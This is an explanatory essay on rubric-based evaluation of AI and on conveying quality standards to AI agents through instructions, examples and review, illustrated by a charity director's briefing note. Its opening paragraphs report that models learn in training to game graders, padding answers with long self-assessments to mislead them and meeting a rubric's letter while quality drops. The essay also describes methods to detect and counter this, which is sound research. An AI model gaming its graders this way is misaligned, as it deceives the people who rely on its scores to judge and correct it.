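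Gaming takes two forms. *MetaRubric* (2026) credits Mahmoud and colleagues with separating failures of the grader from limits of the rubric's design. In the first, the grader marks a criterion as met when it isn't. For example, models have learned to mislead the grader by adding long assessments of their own work. In the second, the response meets the criteria but is still poor, like the shelter report with six boxes ticked. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites the same researchers for the finding that models learn during training to satisfy the letter of a rubric while overall quality falls.

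*Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives a way to measure gaming. Every 20 training steps, the judge used in training and a stronger judge from a different developer's model family both grade the model's responses to new kinds of question. If the training judge's scores increasingly exceed the stronger judge's, the model is probably learning to exploit the training judge's errors. The paper notes that the stronger judge's scores aren't ground truth. Because both judges apply listed criteria, the comparison is good at detecting criteria wrongly marked as met, but much worse at detecting a response that meets every listed criterion and fails on something unlisted.

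The proposed remedies differ in when they act. Rubric Dropout leaves out a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so the rubric varies from step to step. RubricArmor repairs faults in the rubric before training begins. MetaRubric revises the rubric during training in response to the model's errors, which also helps with rubrics that become outdated as the model changes. All three can only use criteria that the rubric's author or the model revising it can recognise.

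### Rubrics that are reliable but not valid

Spangher and colleagues' programs are perfectly reliable, since they give the same result every time, but some have little validity. For mathematical questions, the programs that check correctness predicted which answer the questioner would accept with an AUC of at most 0.55, barely better than chance (0.5). The questioners presumably wanted an answer they could follow as well as a correct one.

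Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, looked for this problem in the rubrics themselves. They list nine ways a rubric can fail. For instance, subjective wording makes it unreliable, and a missing criterion or a badly chosen weight makes it less valid. They took 60 rubrics that human experts had written for testing AI agents on professional and computing tasks, and asked a panel which criteria were essential to each task. They could compare the panel's answers with the weights in 48 of the rubrics, and ten of those gave more credit on the whole to the criteria that the panel thought less essential.

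However, the panel was five characters played by GPT-5.5, such as "cardiac QA paramedic", so where it disagreed with the expert who wrote the rubric, the expert may have been right. The weights and the panel also agreed only weakly in general, with an average correlation of 0.195, so some negative correlations would be likely even without any gross error.

Aich and colleagues also calculated the highest score a response could get if it failed one essential criterion and met all the others. The average was 95 per cent, a result that depends less on the panel's exact ranking. A rubric with many small items can therefore give a high mark to work with a fatal fault, even if every grader agrees about every item. It is also not enough to ask a language model whether a rubric is sound. When Aich and colleagues mixed untouched rubrics with ones they had deliberately damaged, Claude Opus 4.8 recognised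 only 18 per cent of the untouched ones as free of faults.

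## Setting an AI agent's standard of work by written instructions alone

Developers who train a model on a rubric can look at thousands of scored responses and change the rubric when they find a fault. The charity's director has less evidence to work from when she gives a job to an AI agent, because she writes one request, the agent works on it alone, and she sees only the finished work.

### From the director to the finished work

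Her standard has to survive four steps on the way, and each can lose part of it.

| Step | What happens | What can go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The director turns what she wants into a request. | Requirements that she can't put into words, takes for granted or hasn't yet discovered |
| Reading | The agent works out what the request requires. | The level behind words such as "clear", and local facts missing from the request |
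| Checking | The agent compares its drafts with its own reading of the request. | Faults that don't count as faults on that reading |
| Accepting | The director keeps the result or sends it back. | Faults that appear only when somebody uses the work |

Checking can repair only some of the damage. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the agent misreads the request badly enough to spoil the work. If it reads the request correctly, there is a 30 per cent chance that it makes some other serious mistake, and it catches and fixes 90 per cent of those. The chance of a bad result is

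0.2 + (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.1) ≈ 0.22

Without checking, the failure rate would be 0.44, so checking halves the failures. But even perfect checking would leave a rate of 0.2, because an agent that misreads the request also checks its draft against that misreading. A second agent given the same request would help only if it read the request differently.

### Sadler's conditions for a producer

Sadler wrote his 1989 paper partly because of a puzzle. Students often improve very little even when their teachers regularly give them accurate judgements of their work. He concluded that a learner has to do three things:

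- hold a concept of the standard,
- compare the actual level of the work with it, and
- act in a way that closes some of the gap.

Someone who only grades work needs the first two, but someone who produces it needs all three at once, because she compares and corrects the work while making it.

Sadler calls information about the gap between the work and the standard "feedback" when it comes from someone else and "self-monitoring" when the producer generates it. Either way, the information has to lead to a change. He calls a grade "dangling data" if the person who receives it can't act on it. An unsupervised agent gets no feedback from the director until it has finished. It may get some from its tools, such as when its program crashes, but tools mostly test sharp criteria. For everything else, the agent depends on self-monitoring.

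Agents are probably strongest at closing the gap between a draft and the standard, since a language model can reorder the same draft five ways in a few minutes. This helps only if the agent is working towards the right standard. If it takes "persuasive" to mean forceful, every revision will make the report more forceful, and a director who wanted a measured tone will get something worse than the first draft.

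Adding "make it excellent" to the request doesn't supply the missing standard. Sadler cites research in which telling people to do their best often worked little better than giving them no goal, while specific and demanding goals worked best. Hard goals worked partly because they make people try harder, which may not apply to an AI agent. But a specific goal also gives people something to compare their work with, which an agent needs as much as a student does.

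### What an agent already has

A language model has learned from far more reports, memos and essays than any student will read. The director can therefore ask an agent for a briefing note without explaining what one is, and she will probably get a summary at the top, short sections and a recommendation.

Most of the knowledge the agent lacks is local, such as the fact that the councillors habitually read only the summary. Much of it is what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, so the person writing the instructions could include it if she thought of it.

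A new employee starts with the same gaps in his knowledge but has more ways to fill them. He overhears phone calls, notices which drafts are sent back, and remembers his mistakes. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) criticise typical AI assistants for treating each request separately and keeping no lasting record of a professional's judgement. The new employee's early drafts also tend to look like a beginner's, so the director knows to read them closely. An agent fills those gaps with common practice, so its draft can look finished even where the charity does things differently.

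It isn't always obvious which practices are common enough to leave out of a request. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) describes this argument among people who write tasks for Terminal-Bench, a set of difficult computer tasks for testing agents. A reviewer objects that the instructions leave something out, and the task writer replies that it is standard in the field. Bercovich suggests adding the disputed information and running the task again. If a very hard task becomes very easy, the agent had lacked a single fact that fits in a sentence. The director could test a disappointing draft the same way. If adding one sentence about the councillors fixes it, her standard was easy to write down and she had left it out.

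### Criteria that change as people read

She may also leave things out because she doesn't yet know she wants them. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, called this problem criteria drift. They built a tool in which GPT-4 suggests criteria for a model's outputs and writes automatic checks for them. The user grades some outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those grades. Nine practitioners who used language models at work tried it on a task where a model had to extract the names of things such as people and companies from 100 tweets.

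The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out their criteria by grading. One participant remarked, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Some added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two began with the rule that everything extracted must be a proper noun, and failed any output that broke it. After seeing more outputs, both wanted the rule to require only that most of the items be proper nouns.

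Two participants wanted no hashtags in the output, but one meant that the model shouldn't extract anything from "#Nike", while the other wanted "Nike" without the symbol. The tool gave both of them the same check, which looked for the symbol and matched only the second participant's grades. The first participant could explain the rule more exactly only after grading several outputs. An agent given the original rule would have had to guess between two reasonable interpretations.

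Shankar and colleagues conclude that people can't completely settle their criteria before they judge outputs. This is a broad conclusion to draw from nine people who spent about an hour on a task they hadn't chosen. Anyone new to a task will learn what they want as they go, but someone who has done the work for years might be able to say much more at the start.

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used services like theirs to write criteria for good answers to three requests to a language model. Participants then saw three answers to each request and could add or change criteria. The experts stated a good deal beforehand. One dietitian, for example, specified that a recommended cereal should have less than 20 per cent of the daily value for added sugar and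 at least 10 per cent for fibre. On average, each dietitian wrote about 22 criteria before seeing any answers and added or changed about 26 afterwards.

Most of the new criteria weren't trivial, but many concerned presentation. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was understandable until they saw the answers, and then they wrote about four each. Other new criteria concerned safety. One dietitian ruled out paleo diets and carb cycling only after an answer recommended them. She surely already knew that these diets could be harmful, but nothing had prompted her to say so.

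Some of this drift may be imitation rather than discovery. Szymanski and colleagues found that people also wrote criteria for features they had just seen and liked. When one answer opened by stating that a cereal was a poor choice, a dietitian added a criterion that answers should say this right away. That may be a sensible rule, or she may have been copying the example. A director who revises her instructions after reading one agent's drafts could likewise drift towards whatever that agent usually produces.

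Reading outputs one at a time may not be enough to find the right criteria either. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a tool for scoring with language models, argues that users have to compare outputs across scores to see which properties the good ones share and which separate them from the mediocre ones.

### Priorities last longer than levels

Even complete instructions can go out of date, because people's standards change. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt, receive answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The votes they used were all on pairs of models whose versions never changed.

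For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all 14 pairs that came up often in both years, from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent overall. Yet the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024. People kept preferring the same answers but were less willing to call either of them acceptable. The rise also appeared among returning voters, so a change in who was voting can't fully explain it.

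The data didn't include the text of the prompts. Chen and colleagues controlled for language, length and difficulty, but people may still have asked these ageing models for harder things in ways the controls missed. Chen and colleagues also identified voters by network address, which several people can share.

*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) found a similar contrast among experts. In the study, 63 researchers at Duke University rated research ideas twice, typically about three weeks apart, on eight criteria and on overall quality. Both rounds included the same idea by a human author. The researchers' two overall ratings of that idea agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the weight they gave to each criterion stayed much the same.

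The researchers may have been inconsistent rather than drifting in one direction, since the average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues also tuned a language model to the first round of ratings and had it choose ideas for the second. The apparent improvement disappeared once they adjusted for the change in ratings of the repeated idea. But that test was rather weak, because nearly half of the ideas in the second round had already been in the first.

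Together, these results suggest that written instructions record priorities better than they record required levels of quality. A director who writes "accuracy matters more than style" will probably still agree with it next year, but she may no longer mean the same thing by "accurate enough". Judging old work again can help reveal such a change. Chen and colleagues estimated each month's change from votes on other models that had stayed the same, and subtracting it reduced the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. By the same reasoning, if the director now thinks less of a report she accepted last year, she has become stricter, and her instructions need a new example.

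### Conventions that an agent didn't look for

An agent might make up for missing detail in a request by investigating, such as by opening the charity's old reports or searching a software project's files. In *PRAXIS*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that coding agents often fail to investigate unwritten conventions because they don't recognise that anything is missing.

Jiang and colleagues tested agents on tasks that require writing part of a specialised program. An agent succeeds only if its code passes every test. An agent called OpenHands, using DeepSeek-V3.2 as its language model, succeeded on 19.1 per cent of the tasks. When they also gave it all the existing code that the new part would rely on, its success rate rose only to roughly 23 per cent. Adding the agent's own summaries of that code made little further difference.

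In one task, the agent had to set up a system that answers questions by searching documents. The program put every user's question into a fixed template before converting it into numbers for the search. For the search to work well, the stored passages had to go through the same template, but no document stated this. The agent converted the passages without the template. It also didn't register the language model in the shared directory where other parts of the program would look for it, so those parts would have used a different model. The code ran without an error message but passed none of the tests. According to Jiang and colleagues, the agent's record of its work showed no sign that it had looked for either convention.

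They then had agents learn the conventions by practice. They removed existing functions from a program, had an agent rewrite them, ran the old and new versions on the same inputs, and showed the agent where the results differed. The agent had up to three rounds to correct its code, and then wrote notes on what it had missed. On later tasks, whenever the agent opened related code, the system automatically showed it the relevant notes. The practice functions were different from those in the test.

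| Language model | Agent | Success without notes | Success with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 16.0% | 42.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | OpenHands | 19.1% | 32.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | SWE-Agent | 26.0% | 35.1% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | OpenHands | 26.0% | 27.5% |

The gains are large for GPT-5.5 and tiny for Qwen3.6-Plus. GPT-5.5 also did worst without the notes, which is strange because it is generally a stronger model. Jiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5's training covered less of these specialised fields.

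They call the missing information tacit knowledge and say it is hard to find by reading code. Their results partly contradict this. When they skipped the practice and extracted notes directly from the code, DeepSeek-V3.2 with OpenHands still reached 27.5 per cent, which preserved about two thirds of the full gain. Much of the knowledge was therefore readable in the code, but the agent needed someone to make it look and to give it the answer at the right time. The knowledge could also be written down, since the notes are ordinary text.

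The director could try a version of this practice by giving an agent the request and source material for an old briefing note, but not the note itself, and comparing its draft with the note she sent. Each difference might reveal a convention she had forgotten to mention. The comparison is harder than with code, where any difference in a program's results is probably a mistake. Two good notes can differ in almost every sentence, so she would have to decide which differences matter.

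### Tests passed and work accepted

An agent may also produce work that passes every check it can run but still falls short of what people want. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures this gap. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An agent changes the code to solve a problem, and the change counts as correct if it passes automatic tests. In the projects themselves, a change also has to satisfy a maintainer, who decides what goes into the program.

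Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI, of which 265 had passed the tests. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. They didn't know who or what had written each change.

The maintainers accepted 68 per cent of the human changes. METR treated this as the highest rate anyone could expect, so a model scored 50 per cent if the maintainers accepted 34 per cent of its changes. After this adjustment, models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

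Unwritten standards explain only part of the gap. Some rejected changes had poor style or ignored a project's conventions, the kind of fault Sadler's argument predicts. But others broke other parts of the program or didn't solve the original problem, and better tests could have caught many of those. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic tools, and METR points out that they might have recognised some of the human changes.

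METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of satisfying a maintainer. Each model had one attempt and so received no feedback, in Sadler's sense, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments on it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, so newer models may satisfy more of these unwritten standards.

When no tests exist, an agent has to write its own checks. Szymanski and colleagues also asked five language models to write criteria, first from the request alone and then after seeing the answers. The criteria that the models added in the second step mostly described what the answers already contained, while people often added criteria for something missing or wrong. For example, one model wrote that answers should explain the glycaemic index, while a dietitian wrote that they should avoid the term. An agent that writes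 its checklist while looking at its own draft may therefore write one that the draft is bound to pass. The models in the study were from 2024 or earlier and had very simple instructions, and current ones may well be more critical.

### The case for a short request

Bercovich thinks it is usually a mistake to make requests longer to cover what they leave out. In his experience with Terminal-Bench, the best instructions are brief, put the goal first and let the agent decide how to reach it. Authors too often prescribe steps when they should describe the end result. He expects a capable agent to understand what an experienced engineer would, without a list of everything that might go wrong.

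He also thinks that every extra word can introduce an ambiguity or a requirement that nobody will check. Few people write a full page of exact requirements by hand. When a task comes with one, he suspects that a language model wrote it and nobody checked the details, so the instructions can be precise and still wrong.

A result from Jiang and colleagues supports his worry about extra text. They tested SWE-Exp, a method that collects lessons from an agent's earlier tasks and gives them to the agent for new tasks. OpenHands with DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded on 19.1 per cent of tasks without these lessons and 7.8 per cent with them. Jiang and colleagues attribute the drop to lessons that were too general and that nobody had checked for quality. Their own, more specific notes improved the agent's performance.

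Bercovich bases his advice on experience and reports no experiment comparing short requests with long ones. He restricts it to tasks where a program can reliably tell a right result from a wrong one. He would reject "make this game more fun" because judging it is subjective. Sadler would exclude most of Bercovich's tasks from his argument because judging them is not subjective. Their advice therefore largely concerns different kinds of work, and both can be right.

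Part of Bercovich's advice still applies to open-ended work. An agent can often work out several requirements from one sentence about purpose. If the director writes "the chair will have to defend this to her committee", a capable agent can infer that the note should anticipate questions and avoid claims that are easy to attack. The director would need several rules to say the same, and would probably forget one. But Bercovich also admits that many tasks become trivial once they are properly specified, because their authors had left out something they thought was obvious. A short request therefore works best when it includes the purpose and any local facts that the agent can't infer.

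### A two-page briefing note

In an invented example, the council's housing committee will vote on Thursday on whether to fund the winter shelter. The director wants a briefing note for the committee's chair. She gives an agent the shelter report she accepted, the charity's accounts and this request:

> Write a two-page briefing note for the chair of the housing committee, which votes on Thursday whether to fund our winter shelter. Put the recommendation and the cost in the first paragraph. Give a source for every figure. Deal with the main objection. Write clearly.

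Before she sends it, she sorts what she wants by how she can convey it.

| How she can convey it | What she wants |
|---|---|
| As a rule that someone can check | At most two pages; recommendation and cost in the first paragraph; a source for every figure; figures that match their sources |
| As a description | The chair understands council budgets but not homelessness services. She supports the shelter and has to defend it to her colleagues. The main objection is the one they are most likely to raise, which is that the shelter will go over budget. |
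| With an example | How much doubt to admit; how strongly to press the case; how much detail the chair can use |

The request already included nearly all the checkable rules but not the descriptions, so she spends five minutes adding them. This probably improves the note more than anything else she could do. The agent then writes two drafts, which differ mainly in how they handle the budget objection.

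**Draft A:** "Staffing will cost £110,000, based on quotations from two agencies (report, page 8). The charity has kept its day centre within budget for six years (annual accounts) and will review the shelter's staffing costs every month."

**Draft B:** "The staffing estimate of £110,000 rests on quotations from only two agencies (report, page 8). If staff cost a fifth more, the shelter would need another £22,000 but would still be the cheapest option (report, page 8)."

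Both drafts are two pages long, have a source for every figure, deal with the right objection and are easy to read. The director sends B because a chair who had read only draft A would have no answer if a committee member asked what happens if the estimate is too low. The director would also have rejected a draft that listed all nine uncertainties in the report, because the chair would have struggled to find the one that mattered.

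She could add a rule that the note must show the effect of higher staffing costs. That would fix this note but wouldn't help with the next one, which may be about a lease. A more general rule would be "admit any weakness that could affect the decision, and say whether it does". This is a good rule, and she might not have thought of it without seeing the two drafts. But the agent would still have to decide how likely a problem must be before it "could affect the decision".

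So she adds an annotated case, in the form of one of Sadler's triplets. It is last year's briefing note about moving the day centre:

- **Work:** the whole note, together with the original request and a paragraph she removed before sending it.
- **Decision:** good enough to send after that one cut.
- **Reasons:** "Paragraph 4 admits that our visitor count covers only six weeks, then shows that the move still pays for itself if the real figure is a quarter lower. That's as much doubt as the chair could use. I cut the paragraph about the rent review in 2031 because it couldn't have changed anyone's vote."

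There is some evidence that written reasons help. Weber and Taneja found that a model's answers to professional questions scored 0.717 out of 1 when it only had access to an expert's documents, and 0.957 when it also had a structured account of the expert's method and style. This evidence is weak, because Weber and Taneja work for the company that developed the system, another language model gave the scores, and two of the six scoring criteria were how well the answers matched the expert's method and style. But the result fits Cho and colleagues' finding that novice tutors learned much less from example conversations without well-chosen guidance.

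The case shows the agent how to handle the staffing estimate. A figure based on two quotations is weak in much the same way as one based on a six-week count, so the agent should admit the weakness in its note, quantify it and say whether the recommendation still holds. The case also gives the agent a reason to leave out remote problems. Because the director included the paragraph she cut, the agent has an example of what to leave out as well as what to keep.

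It doesn't settle the cases between them. If a neighbour's appeal might delay the shelter's opening by a month, the agent has to decide whether that possible delay is more like the six-week count or the rent review. It also doesn't show what to do for a different reader, such as a councillor who opposes the shelter and would quote any admission of doubt against it. The agent might also wrongly conclude that every note needs a caveat in its fourth paragraph.

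She can test whether the case works before relying on it. She gives the agent five pairs of old drafts, each with one she sent and one she rejected even though it met the request, and asks it to pick the one she sent, with and without the case. An agent that guessed would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right. She should also present each pair in both orders, since Shankar and colleagues note that the order of the options can affect a language model's choice.

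A reviewer still has to read the note. A program or a colleague can check the page limit and the position of the recommendation, so the director should look at how the note deals with the objection and at anything that her request and the case didn't anticipate. Suppose the chair's brother owns one of the two staffing agencies. Nothing in the agent's files mentions this, so the agent has no reason to look for it, but the director recognizes the agency's name and knows that the note can't go out as it is.

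The director's verdict on the note may change again after Thursday. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) describes a two-week study in which eight people rated a language model's answers and could revise their ratings later. Some changed their minds after running the code or trying the recipe the model gave them. If the committee spends half an hour on a question the note didn't cover, the director will think less of the note, even though she was happy to send it. She can add a sentence about this to the reasons she keeps with the note, so the next agent can use it.
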